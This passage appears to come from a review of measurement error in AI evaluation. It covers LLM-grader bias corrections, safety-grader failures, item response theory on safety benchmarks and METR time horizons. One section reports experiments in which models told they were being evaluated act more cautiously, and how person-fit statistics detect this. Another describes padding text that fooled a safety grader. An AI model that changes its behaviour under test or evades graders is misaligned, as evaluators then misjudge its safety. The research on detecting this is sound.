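This seems to make Rogan–Gladen the better choice for reusing labels, and it explains why evaluators might label one system's responses and apply the error rates to the next system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when the grader's error rates differ between the systems. His results are consistent with those of Lee and colleagues, who prove that reuse works under invariance, meaning that the error rates are the same for both systems, and acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt could violate it. PPI++ also relies on invariance when evaluators apply it to one system with labels from another. Fiedler shows that the only λ that then gives an unbiased estimate under invariance is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into Rogan–Gladen.

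### How a shared correction can reverse a comparison

In the following example, evaluators have human labels only for system A and use A's error rates to correct both pass rates. For each system, the grader's sensitivity equals its specificity, but both are higher for system B than for system A.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| J | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
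| Pass rate | 0.530 | 0.535 |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 0.600 | 0.617 |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 0.600 | 0.550 |

A is better by 5 percentage points, but the shared correction puts B ahead by 1.7. Using B's error rates for both systems also puts B ahead, by 0.550 to 0.543. Subtracting one corrected score from the other cancels the specificity terms and leaves the difference in pass rates divided by J. As long as J is positive, a shared correction can therefore enlarge the raw difference but cannot change its sign.

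Suppose the evaluators know A's error rates exactly. With 1,000 responses from each system, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.129 to 0.162, which includes the true value of −0.05. With 10,000 responses, it runs from −0.029 to 0.063 and excludes the true value. With 100,000, it runs from 0.002 to 0.031, and the evaluators would report a statistically significant lead for the worse system. The extra responses make the estimates of the two pass rates more precise, but either system could still be the better one given those rates. This is an instance of the confounding between parameters and discrepancy.

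Fiedler derives the size of the error. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is higher by a, and its specificity higher by b, on the new system than on the system that supplied the labels. With unlimited data, the new system's corrected accuracy is wrong by

(t × a − (1 − t) × b) / J

where J comes from the borrowed error rates. For system B, a and b are both 0.2, so the error is (0.11 − 0.09)/0.3, or about 0.067. The two effects almost cancel, but dividing by 0.3 more than triples what remains. If sensitivity rises while specificity falls, they add up instead.

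### Fiedler's simulations and exam questions

Fiedler ran two sets of simulations in which system B was truly better than system A by 0.05 and the grader's sensitivity equalled its specificity. He judged each method by its bias and its *coverage*, the share of its 95% intervals that contained the true difference.

In the first set, he varied the grader's J for system A and kept J for system B 0.05 higher. Intervals from the shared Rogan–Gladen correction contained the true value too rarely even at moderate values of J, and did worse as J fell. Giving each system its own error rates removed much of the bias but gave high variance. PPI++ with labels from both systems had coverage close to 95% throughout.

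In the second set, he fixed J at 0.3 for system A and increased the gap between the systems from zero. The bias of the shared correction grew steadily with the gap. Once the gap reached 0.3, the correction had more bias and lower coverage than the uncorrected grades. PPI++ stayed comparatively stable. The conditions favoured methods with separate labels, because the simulated data matched their assumptions.

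He then tried the methods on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects, where an answer key shows which responses are correct. Fiedler tested Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B as graders. He removed the final answer from each response and asked the grader whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. He used a third of the questions as the calibration set. For the shared correction he used only Qwen's labels, to mimic comparing an established system with a new one that has no labels. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

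| Subject and grader | True difference | Raw grades | Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates | Rogan–Gladen with each system's own | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.003 | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.037 (−0.176 to 0.081) | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.003 | −0.038 (−0.070 to −0.007) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) | −0.008 (−0.086 to 0.072) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |
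| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.048 | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.002 (−0.635 to 0.528) | 0.149 (0.059 to 0.237) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.048 | −0.115 (−0.165 to −0.063) | −0.218 (−0.341 to −0.117) | −0.066 (−0.641 to 0.346) | 0.137 (0.042 to 0.224) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but the raw grades and the shared correction both ranked it clearly lower. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.094 on Gemma 3's responses (interval −0.056 to 0.247) and 0.382 on Qwen's (0.276 to 0.494). Most of this gap came from sensitivity, since the grader passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct responses but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. It passed 69.9% of Gemma 3's responses overall. Correcting that figure with the grader's error rates on Qwen's responses gives an accuracy of about 0.24, but Gemma 3's true accuracy was 0.766.

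The maths results show the risk of using a significance test to decide whether models can share a correction. Mistral Large's J was 0.119 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen, with an interval from −0.253 to 0.016. Because the interval includes zero, evaluators might conclude that the error rates were similar enough to share. Yet the shared correction produced a confident difference where almost none existed. Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates explains 0.054 of the 0.073 by which the correction underestimated Gemma 3.

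PPI++ got the direction right in biology but made Gemma 3's lead about three times too large, and its confidence interval with Mistral Large did not contain the true value. Since the estimates were similar with both graders, the error probably arose because the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma 3. When a grader is this weak, PPI++ depends mainly on the human labels, so the error from an unlucky sample passes almost fully into the estimate.

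A comparison can also be correct by chance, which can make an unreliable grader seem reliable to an evaluator who checks only the ranking. On law questions, Mistral Large marked 72.3% of Gemma 3's responses and 69.8% of Qwen's as correct, although the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The errors nearly cancelled, so the measured difference was 2.5 percentage points and the true difference was 2.6.

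### Safety graders on unfamiliar responses

Safety graders have been unreliable on responses unlike those their developers validated them on, and a change in style alone can cause errors. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took 100 responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news items or stories. People's labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. On the stories, the share of unsafe responses that the HarmBench grader missed rose from 12% to 36%. ShieldGemma's miss rate rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's from 2% to 12%. LLaMA Guard's fell slightly, but it flagged more safe responses. With only 50 unsafe responses, each one counts for 2 percentage points, so the smaller changes could be noise.

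The WildGuard result also shows that comparing J alone can miss important changes in a grader's errors. On stories, WildGuard's sensitivity fell by 0.10 and its specificity rose by 0.06, so J fell only from 0.86 to 0.82. But both changes lower the estimate that Fiedler's formula gives with the original error rates. If half of a set of stories were unsafe, the corrected estimate would be about 41%. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside J, and evaluators need to compare both rates between systems.

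Eiras and colleagues also tested adding text to responses to mislead graders. When they placed one kind of harmless text before and after the harmful content, WildGuard missed every unsafe response. This is a more severe test than a change of style because it assumes someone is trying to defeat the grader.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety graders with human labels on responses from four AI systems to several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench grader was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% accurate on Gemma-27B's. In a balanced sample, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so these accuracies give J values of −0.10 and 0.16, which are too close to zero for any correction to help much.

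People had labelled only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, so the results don't give the graders' error rates over a whole evaluation. They suggest that graders have trouble with the ambiguous cases, which decide whether an attack counts as successful.

On some requests, the four graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* agreed almost unanimously but were still often wrong, and averaging their scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings. Averaging over graders, as Messing proposes, can't remove errors that they share.

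A grader's overall agreement can look acceptable even when its sensitivity is zero. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders label the same 900 responses as refusing, evading, complying or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader on 78.0% of them but never used the "complying" label, which the reference had given to 128 responses. The reference labelled 71.6% of the responses as refusals, so a grader that called every response a refusal would have had 71.6% agreement.

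Most of the missing cases were labeled "evading". The instructions described evasion partly as retreating into fiction or an educational overview, and many of the attacks asked for harmful content in just that form. The smaller graders therefore classified story-framed responses as evasion even when they contained the harmful detail. The reference labels also came from a grader and could be wrong, but Bin Safi's four human annotators found more compliance than the reference did, so it probably didn't exaggerate the problem. Counting how often each grader uses each label is an easy way to detect this kind of failure, but it can miss a grader that uses every label at a plausible rate and assigns them to the wrong responses.

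Graders can also err when the topic or safety policy changes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders were better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 graders and found that they could use new information but seldom changed a verdict when the context or definition of safety conflicted with their prior judgement. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a grader will apply a new safety policy written into its instructions.

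### When harm is rare

These errors matter more when few responses are unsafe. Suppose the true rate of unsafe responses is 1%, and human labels from older systems show that the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99. In 10,000 responses, the grader flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 99 of the 9,900 safe ones, so more than half the flags are false alarms. Correcting the flag rate of 1.89% with these error rates recovers the true rate of 1%. The table shows what happens if specificity is slightly different for the new system.

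| Specificity on the new system | Share flagged | Estimate using the old error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.88% | 2.11% |
| 0.99 | 1.89% | 1.00% |
| 0.995 | 1.40% | 0.44% |
| 0.999 | 1.00% | 0% |

In the last row, the grader works better on the new system than on the old ones, and the evaluators conclude that there is no harm because the correction subtracts about 99 false alarms that the grader no longer raises. A fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 is ten times larger than the fall in specificity from 0.99 to 0.98, but it would lower the estimate only to 0.89%. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 99% of responses that are harmless.

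Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of false alarms. Researchers often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any of its responses. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, 100 harmless attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. On one small model, Gemma-3-1B, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack tested, but it had the lowest success rate after a correction for false alarms.

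### Labelling a sample from every system

To find out whether a grader's error rates have changed from one system to another, evaluators can have people label a random sample of each system's responses, then compare the grader's sensitivity and specificity across systems. If these differ, evaluators can correct each system's results using its own labels. Fiedler suggests that once evaluators have shown that a grader's error rates are stable across a set of systems, they can share labels among those systems in later evaluations, but a system outside the set still needs its own sample.

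Comparing two systems this way means labelling at least twice as many responses, and detecting a modest difference in error rates takes far more. In the maths test, with about 430 labelled responses from each system, the difference between their Js was uncertain by about 0.13 either way. Reducing that to 0.05 would take roughly 3,100 from each. Fiedler had an answer key, but safety evaluators have to pay people to read the responses, and those people don't always agree. On samples of about 40 responses, pairs of Bin Safi's annotators gave the same label 85% of the time for one system and 79% for another.

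Once evaluators have human labels for every system, the grader may add little. Lee and colleagues compare their correction with averaging the same number of human labels. If sensitivity equals specificity, the correction can be more precise only when J exceeds about 0.71. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. PPI++ makes better use of a weak grader, but the benefit is still limited. Even with unlimited graded responses, its estimate would have 9% less variance than the human average for system A in the earlier example, and 49% less for system B.

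A random sample is inefficient when harm is rare, because at a 1% rate 200 responses would contain only about two unsafe ones. To estimate sensitivity, evaluators can collect unsafe responses from systems with planted faults, though these responses may not resemble the new system's failures. They can also have people check every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. In the example with a 1% rate of harm, checking the 189 flagged responses would identify 90 unsafe ones and remove all the false alarms. A sample of 1,000 unflagged responses would contain about one unsafe response if the grader still missed 10% of unsafe responses, but about seven if it now missed 70%. With about 1,200 labels per system, evaluators could therefore usually detect a large fall in sensitivity, but they couldn't measure a small one.

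## Errors in how scores are combined into one scale

Even when every response is labeled correctly, evaluators have to combine thousands of labels into one score, usually by averaging. Suppose assistant A refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 25% of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Assistant B refuses 60% of the harmful requests and answers 60% of the harmless ones. Both average 60%, although A mostly fails by refusing harmless requests, while B helps with 40% of harmful ones.

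The average also depends on which benchmarks are in the suite. If the evaluators add a second set of harmful requests much like the first, A's average rises to about 72% and B's stays at 60%, although neither assistant has changed. Averaging makes sense if the benchmarks all measure the same thing. To check whether they do, evaluators need a measurement model that relates the benchmarks to one another.

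### Item response theory

Psychologists developed *item response theory* (IRT) for exams and questionnaires. Applied to AI, it treats each system as a test-taker and each prompt as an item. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system passes an item is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's latent trait, b is the item's *difficulty* and a is its *discrimination*. A system passes half the time when its trait equals the item's difficulty. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance of passing changes around that point. For example, suppose two systems have traits of −1 and 1, and an item has a difficulty of 0. The systems pass it 38% and 62% of the time if its discrimination is 0.5, and 12% and 88% of the time if its discrimination is 2. A single response to the more discriminating item is therefore much better evidence of which system gave it.

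Evaluators estimate all these numbers together from a table of passes and failures. A system's best-fitting trait value depends on the summed discriminations of the items it passed, so passing one item with a discrimination of 2 counts as much as passing four with a discrimination of 0.5. Two systems with equal accuracy can therefore get different trait estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, warns that this can mislead readers who don't know what "ability" means in the formula. An item's weight reflects how well it separates the systems in the calibration set, not how much harm a failure on it would do.

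IRT can separate systems whose scores are all close to perfect. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fits the IRT formula separately to six safety benchmarks. On one, a set of 1,000 hostile dialogues written by people, 67 of 77 systems scored above 95%, but their estimated traits ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. But this finer scale depends on very few responses. A score of 95.7% means 43 failures in 1,000 and a score of 99.9% means only one, so a single grading mistake could double the higher-scoring system's failure count.

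### What the formula assumes

The formula makes several structural assumptions, and each can fail in a recognisable way.

| Assumption | How it might fail | What evaluators would see |
|---|---|---|
| One trait accounts for performance on every item | The suite mixes refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones | Clusters of items that go together, or benchmarks that correlate negatively |
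| Items are independent once the trait is known | Several items are rewordings of one request | Systems pass or fail the whole group together more often than the trait predicts |
| An item works the same way for every family of AI systems | One developer trained its systems on similar prompts | Systems from different families have the same trait but different pass rates on the item |
| The chance of passing rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve | The grader passes some responses whatever they contain | Systems with low traits keep passing difficult items at a steady rate |

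A failure of independence mainly affects the error bar. If a benchmark has 100 requests in five wordings each, and a system always gets the same grade on all five wordings of a request, then its 500 prompts provide only as much information as 100. The formula would give a standard error about 2.2 times too small. The other failures can bias the estimate of the trait itself.

### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 systems

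In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran what appears to be the largest test so far of the one-trait assumption on safety benchmarks. They collected responses from 192 chat systems to 5,255 items in eight benchmarks and graded them with the method each benchmark's designers prescribe. They then dropped items that went unanswered, that every system passed or that every system failed, which left 5,067.

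They fitted the two-parameter formula to each of the eight benchmarks separately, which gave each system one trait estimate per benchmark. They then ran a *factor analysis* on the estimates for the 134 systems with a valid grade on every item. This method looks for a few hidden variables that could produce the correlations between the eight estimates.

A single factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, which measures the mismatch between the correlations the factor implies and the observed ones, was 0.32, and researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, but their CFI, which measures improvement in fit over a baseline with no correlations, was 0.88, short of the usual standard of 0.95. Three factors explained 77% and had a CFI of 0.97.

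Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the first factor *refusal strictness*. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, which all contain harmful requests, lie at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which gives systems higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, lies at the other. Trait estimates from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89 with each other and of −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. Systems that refuse harmful requests more often thus tend to refuse harmless ones more often too, as assistant A did.

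The second factor, *truthfulness*, combines TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that systems should decline. This factor is almost unrelated to strictness. The third, *contextual harm*, combines AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, with Health-ORSC, a set of health requests. This factor has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness.

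The evidence for a third factor is weaker than the evidence against a single one. One version of a standard test for the number of factors gives three and another gives two, and RMSEA doesn't fall to 0.06 with any number of factors tried. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted all the items at once instead of benchmark by benchmark. A second dimension greatly improved predictions for held-out systems, a third helped about half as much, and a fourth added little. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises extra parameters. The researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

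They also caution that the factor names are summaries rather than validated constructs. The three groups of benchmarks also differ in how they are graded, not only in topic. All four benchmarks in the strictness group use a language model as the grader. The two in the contextual harm group are the only ones that search responses for set phrases. The two in the truthfulness group use a classifier and a text-similarity program. Some of the pattern could therefore come from errors that similar graders share. By topic, AdvBench seems to fit better with HarmBench than with a set of health questions. Grading all eight benchmarks by the same method would help show whether the grading methods contribute to the pattern.

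### A consistent scale can still be the wrong one

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested averages that include opposing benchmarks. They averaged HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as their designers score them, then tried to reproduce the resulting ranking of systems from 25 well-chosen items. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request counted as a point, the correlation rose to 0.96. With randomly chosen items, reversing it in the average of all eight benchmarks raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than they got from any of their methods for choosing better items.

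The reversed average is easier to estimate because its parts all measure strictness, but strictness isn't the same as safety. Assistant A, which refuses 95% of harmful requests and 75% of harmless ones, would score 85% on a reversed average of two benchmarks. Assistant B would score 50%, and an assistant that refused everything would score 100%. Factor analysis can therefore show that scores on two benchmarks tend to move in opposite directions, but not how many needless refusals are worth one prevented harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise reporting distinct traits separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

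### Uncertain parameters in the same data

The same study also illustrates a different problem, parameter uncertainty. The researchers randomly split the systems into two halves and fitted the formula to each. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. With an ordinary fit, only 28% remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench.

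This happens partly because the highest estimates tend to belong to items whose first-half results were raised by chance. An item may also happen to separate that half's systems perfectly. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. The researchers therefore used *regularisation*, which penalises extreme values during fitting. The items then kept 68% and 76%.

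Adding more systems to the calibration set would make these estimates even more stable. But the single factor would still fit badly, because neither more systems nor regularisation would make OR-Bench-Hard scores agree with HarmBench scores.

Both problems matter for shortened tests, one of the main uses of IRT. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-item test for each of the three traits and tried the tests on systems excluded from the fitting. For strictness, the average error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. For contextual harm, it was 0.065 compared with 0.067, hardly an improvement. A short test also shares any flaws in the full benchmark, and the researchers state that reproducing a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

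The form of the curve can also hide grading errors. On HarmBench, one criterion favoured a three-parameter formula in which even the weakest system has some chance of passing. The researchers suggest that this floor might come from graders being lenient on some items. If so, the two-parameter formula treats some of that leniency as a property of the items or systems.

### Finding response patterns that don't fit

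IRT also predicts how likely a system is to pass each item, so evaluators can look for systems with unlikely patterns of passes and failures. Suppose four items have the same discrimination, and a system with a trait of 0 should pass them 90%, 70%, 30% and 10% of the time. It has about a 40% chance of passing only the two easiest items and a 0.09% chance of passing only the two hardest. Both patterns give a score of 2 out of 4 and the same trait estimate, but the second suggests that something other than the trait affected the results.

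*Person-fit statistics* measure how surprising such a pattern is. The statistic l_z takes the logarithm of the probability of the system's responses, subtracts the value expected for its estimated trait, and divides by the standard deviation. A very negative result means the responses are improbable for a system with that trait.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether person-fit could detect systems that act more cautiously under test. They ran AI systems on 196 HarmBench items with a hidden instruction saying they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, only to the harm category where the system was weakest, or only to items with a trigger phrase. It was worded plainly, with a persona, or with an incentive. The researchers flagged a run if its person-fit statistic, l_z, was lower than that of 90% of 171 ordinary systems, so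 one ordinary system in ten would be flagged falsely. The table shows how many runs they flagged.

| Framing | Weakest category only | Trigger phrase only | Every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Persona | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Incentive | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All framings | 28 of 31 (90%) | 29 of 30 (97%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Selective caution produced improbable patterns, because a system would refuse hard items in one category while still failing easier ones elsewhere. Caution on every item mostly went unnoticed, and the formula explains why. If a system becomes more cautious by an amount c throughout, its chance of passing an item becomes

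1 / (1 + e^(−a((θ + c) − b)))

This is exactly the formula for an ordinary system with a trait of θ + c. The change in behaviour is a change in structure, since the system no longer responds under test as it otherwise would, but the trait parameter absorbs it completely. The fit looks good, and no statistic based on that one set of responses can reveal the change. The simple machine's efficiency absorbed friction in a similar way, though only in part, so its residuals still had a faint arch. (Person-fit did catch most of the uniform runs with the incentive framing, perhaps because that instruction affected some items more than others.)

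To detect uniform caution, the researchers compared each system's trait on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same system. The instruction raised the trait by a median of 1.69 in the uniform runs, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 in the selective ones. The comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, including all the plain and persona runs that person-fit had missed. Together, the two methods caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. But a system is flagged if it fails either check, so their combined false alarm rate is at least the 10% of person-fit alone.

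The researchers summarised these results differently in an online post, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. The paper says that person-fit catches at least 80% of selective runs in every framing, while the post gives totals over all framings of 90% and 97%, so these figures are consistent. However, the post attributes the 94% to 97% figure to *fingerprinting*, in which auditors compare a system's answers with its stored answers item by item, and says that the figure also covers systems swapped behind an API. The paper attributes it to person-fit and the trait comparison together, and only for the cautious runs. The paper's account is probably right, because it describes each test separately and gives a different result for fingerprinting, which correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct systems.

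The post also describes the concern as a system deliberately performing poorly. The instructions in the experiment had the opposite effect on HarmBench and made systems look safer than they were, which is more worrying in a safety evaluation.

Earlier records help only if the system behaved normally when the evaluators made them. If a system has been cautious in every test, comparing the results will show no change. Evaluators would need records from ordinary use to notice that it acts differently in tests. The experiments relied on instructions in a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained to change their behaviour may be harder to catch.

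### Items that favour some families of systems

A single trait score can also hide differences between families of AI systems. Suppose two families both refuse 90% of ordinary harmful requests, but the second refuses only 55% of harmful requests framed as stories. On a benchmark where 20% of the requests are stories, the second family scores 83%. A one-trait model treats this as slightly lower strictness on all requests, so it underestimates the family's refusal rate on ordinary requests and overestimates it on stories. If stories make up 60% of the harmful requests in actual use, the family's overall refusal rate will be 69%.

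Psychometricians say an item shows *differential item functioning* when test-takers from different groups have the same level of a trait but different chances of passing the item. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for it in five capability benchmarks across five model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They split the systems' publishers into two groups and used one group's systems to find the items that depended least on family after adjusting for ability. They then ranked the other group's systems on those items alone, weighted to keep the original mix of topics and difficulty.

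The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families swapped places. Close comparisons were much less stable. Among pairs originally within one percentage point of each other on MMLU-Pro, 47.1% swapped places, compared with 18.5% when Zheng and Yang chose the same number of items at random. They found a similar excess on three other benchmarks but not on WinoGrande, where about a third of close pairs swapped under both selection methods.

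No family gained consistently, so the results don't show that benchmarks favour one developer. Zheng and Yang also don't claim that their chosen items measure ability better. An item on which one family does unusually well may test a real skill of that family. Their adjustment for ability may also be incomplete, because the four benchmarks had a smaller excess of swaps under a different method. The study covers capability rather than safety, but if a system's safety score lies within a point or so of an evaluator's limit, the choice of items could similarly decide whether it passes.

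### Systems that fail on different items

In the two-parameter formula, a system with a higher trait has a better chance on every single item. Real systems often break this rule, even within a family. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied 1,348 systems on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. They placed systems and items as points on a map and used the formula

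log-odds of passing = system's overall level + item's easiness − distance between them

A system can then do well on nearby items and badly on distant ones, whatever its overall level. On many tasks, the items were grouped on the map by their correct answers. The Web of Lies task has 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". The system BgGPT got every "Yes" item right and every "No" item wrong, and another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Both scored about 50%, as if they were guessing, but neither system's results were random. An assistant that refuses everything would show the same kind of pattern on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

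Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each system's score rose or fell depending on which answer category was correct. A system based on Phi and another based on DeepSeek had total scores 14 items apart, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Removing the estimated effect of the answer category moved the Phi system from 396th place to 814th and the DeepSeek system from 344th to 97th.

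Neither ranking is automatically correct. In a separate comparison of 17 systems, Luo and colleagues obtained a second ranking by scoring the text of each answer instead of its letter. Adjusting the letter-based scores for answer effects lowered their correlation with this ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. A more flexible structure can show evaluators where two systems differ, but they still have to decide which differences belong in the score.

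Outsiders can run such checks only if developers publish results for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues this and describes how factor analysis of individual items can help show whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or an artefact of its format.

### When a single scale is good enough

Capability benchmark scores usually correlate positively, so factor analysis tends to find one large general factor, but it is less clear what this factor represents. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), analysed 4,395 language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Factor scores also rose with model size, and Kearns argues that the supposed general ability is largely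 a proxy for size.

Kearns proposes a *structured capabilities model*, in which size influences several distinct capabilities, and these affect scores through an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. Kearns attributes the absence of a dominant factor to including size. But a version with the curve and without size gave nearly the same result, 41% and 37%, so the shape of the curve seems to have made most of the difference. The number of abilities an analyst finds can therefore depend on an assumption about how ability turns into scores.

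Adding size improved the fit even after a penalty for complexity. The evidence that the new structure predicts better is weaker. Its average squared error on tasks left out of the fitting was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an established method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A scale can be useful without describing the structure of ability correctly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use one number for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it can't fully describe what an AI system can do. Their formula resembles the two-parameter formula but predicts a system's average score on a whole benchmark. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two systems that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other systems that share benchmarks with each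 of them. The scale can therefore track progress over years, even though individual benchmarks soon become too easy. The research organisation Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The single number fits capability scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance in benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It would fit the eight safety benchmarks much less well. Kearns's 19 tasks had an average correlation of 0.64 with one another, while the safety benchmarks, scored as their designers intended, averaged only 0.10. A single scale loses some detail when nearly all scores rise together, but it loses most of the information when some rise as others fall.

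The detail lost in a single score can matter for safety. Ho and colleagues found that Claude systems did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini systems showed the opposite pattern. If a company tightened its protections against cyberattacks once a system reached a certain overall capability, it would act too late for systems that are unusually good at coding. The scale also depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions or answers.

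The numbers on the scale have no meaning by themselves, since adding a constant to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore related them to *time horizons*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the systems with known time horizons, kept the rest for validation, and report that capability accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond alone accounts for 75%, and the median across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data is 62%. This is good evidence that the scale measures something beyond the benchmarks used to build it. But a forecast that converts capability into time horizons also depends on the assumptions used to estimate those horizons.

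## Errors in the curve from task length to success

A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. It may finish such a task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended. METR, a research non-profit, devised the measure and gives estimates for leading systems in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

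Evaluators use time horizons to judge dangerous autonomy because a system that can complete long technical projects alone might be able to take over AI research. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as part of judging whether it could fully automate AI research and development. METR also considered whether Sol had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

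### Fitting a horizon and a slope

Until METR added longer tasks in November 2026, its suite had 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

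METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, the time a human takes to complete the task. Item response theory uses the same S-shaped curve, but with an item's estimated difficulty in place of human time. METR fits two parameters for each system. The horizon h is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, and the slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 0.66 if β is 0.6, and by about 0.52 if β is 0.95.

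Setting P to 80% gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A system with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. A system with h = 9 hours and β = 0.95 has an 80% horizon of 9 × 0.232, or about 2.1 hours, even though its 50% horizon is shorter.

### When better results lower the estimate

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of its own assumptions, focusing mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours.

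The two pairs of parameters above closely match the fits before and after the change. The table shows the predicted chance of success for each pair.

| Task length | h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 | h = 9 hours, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
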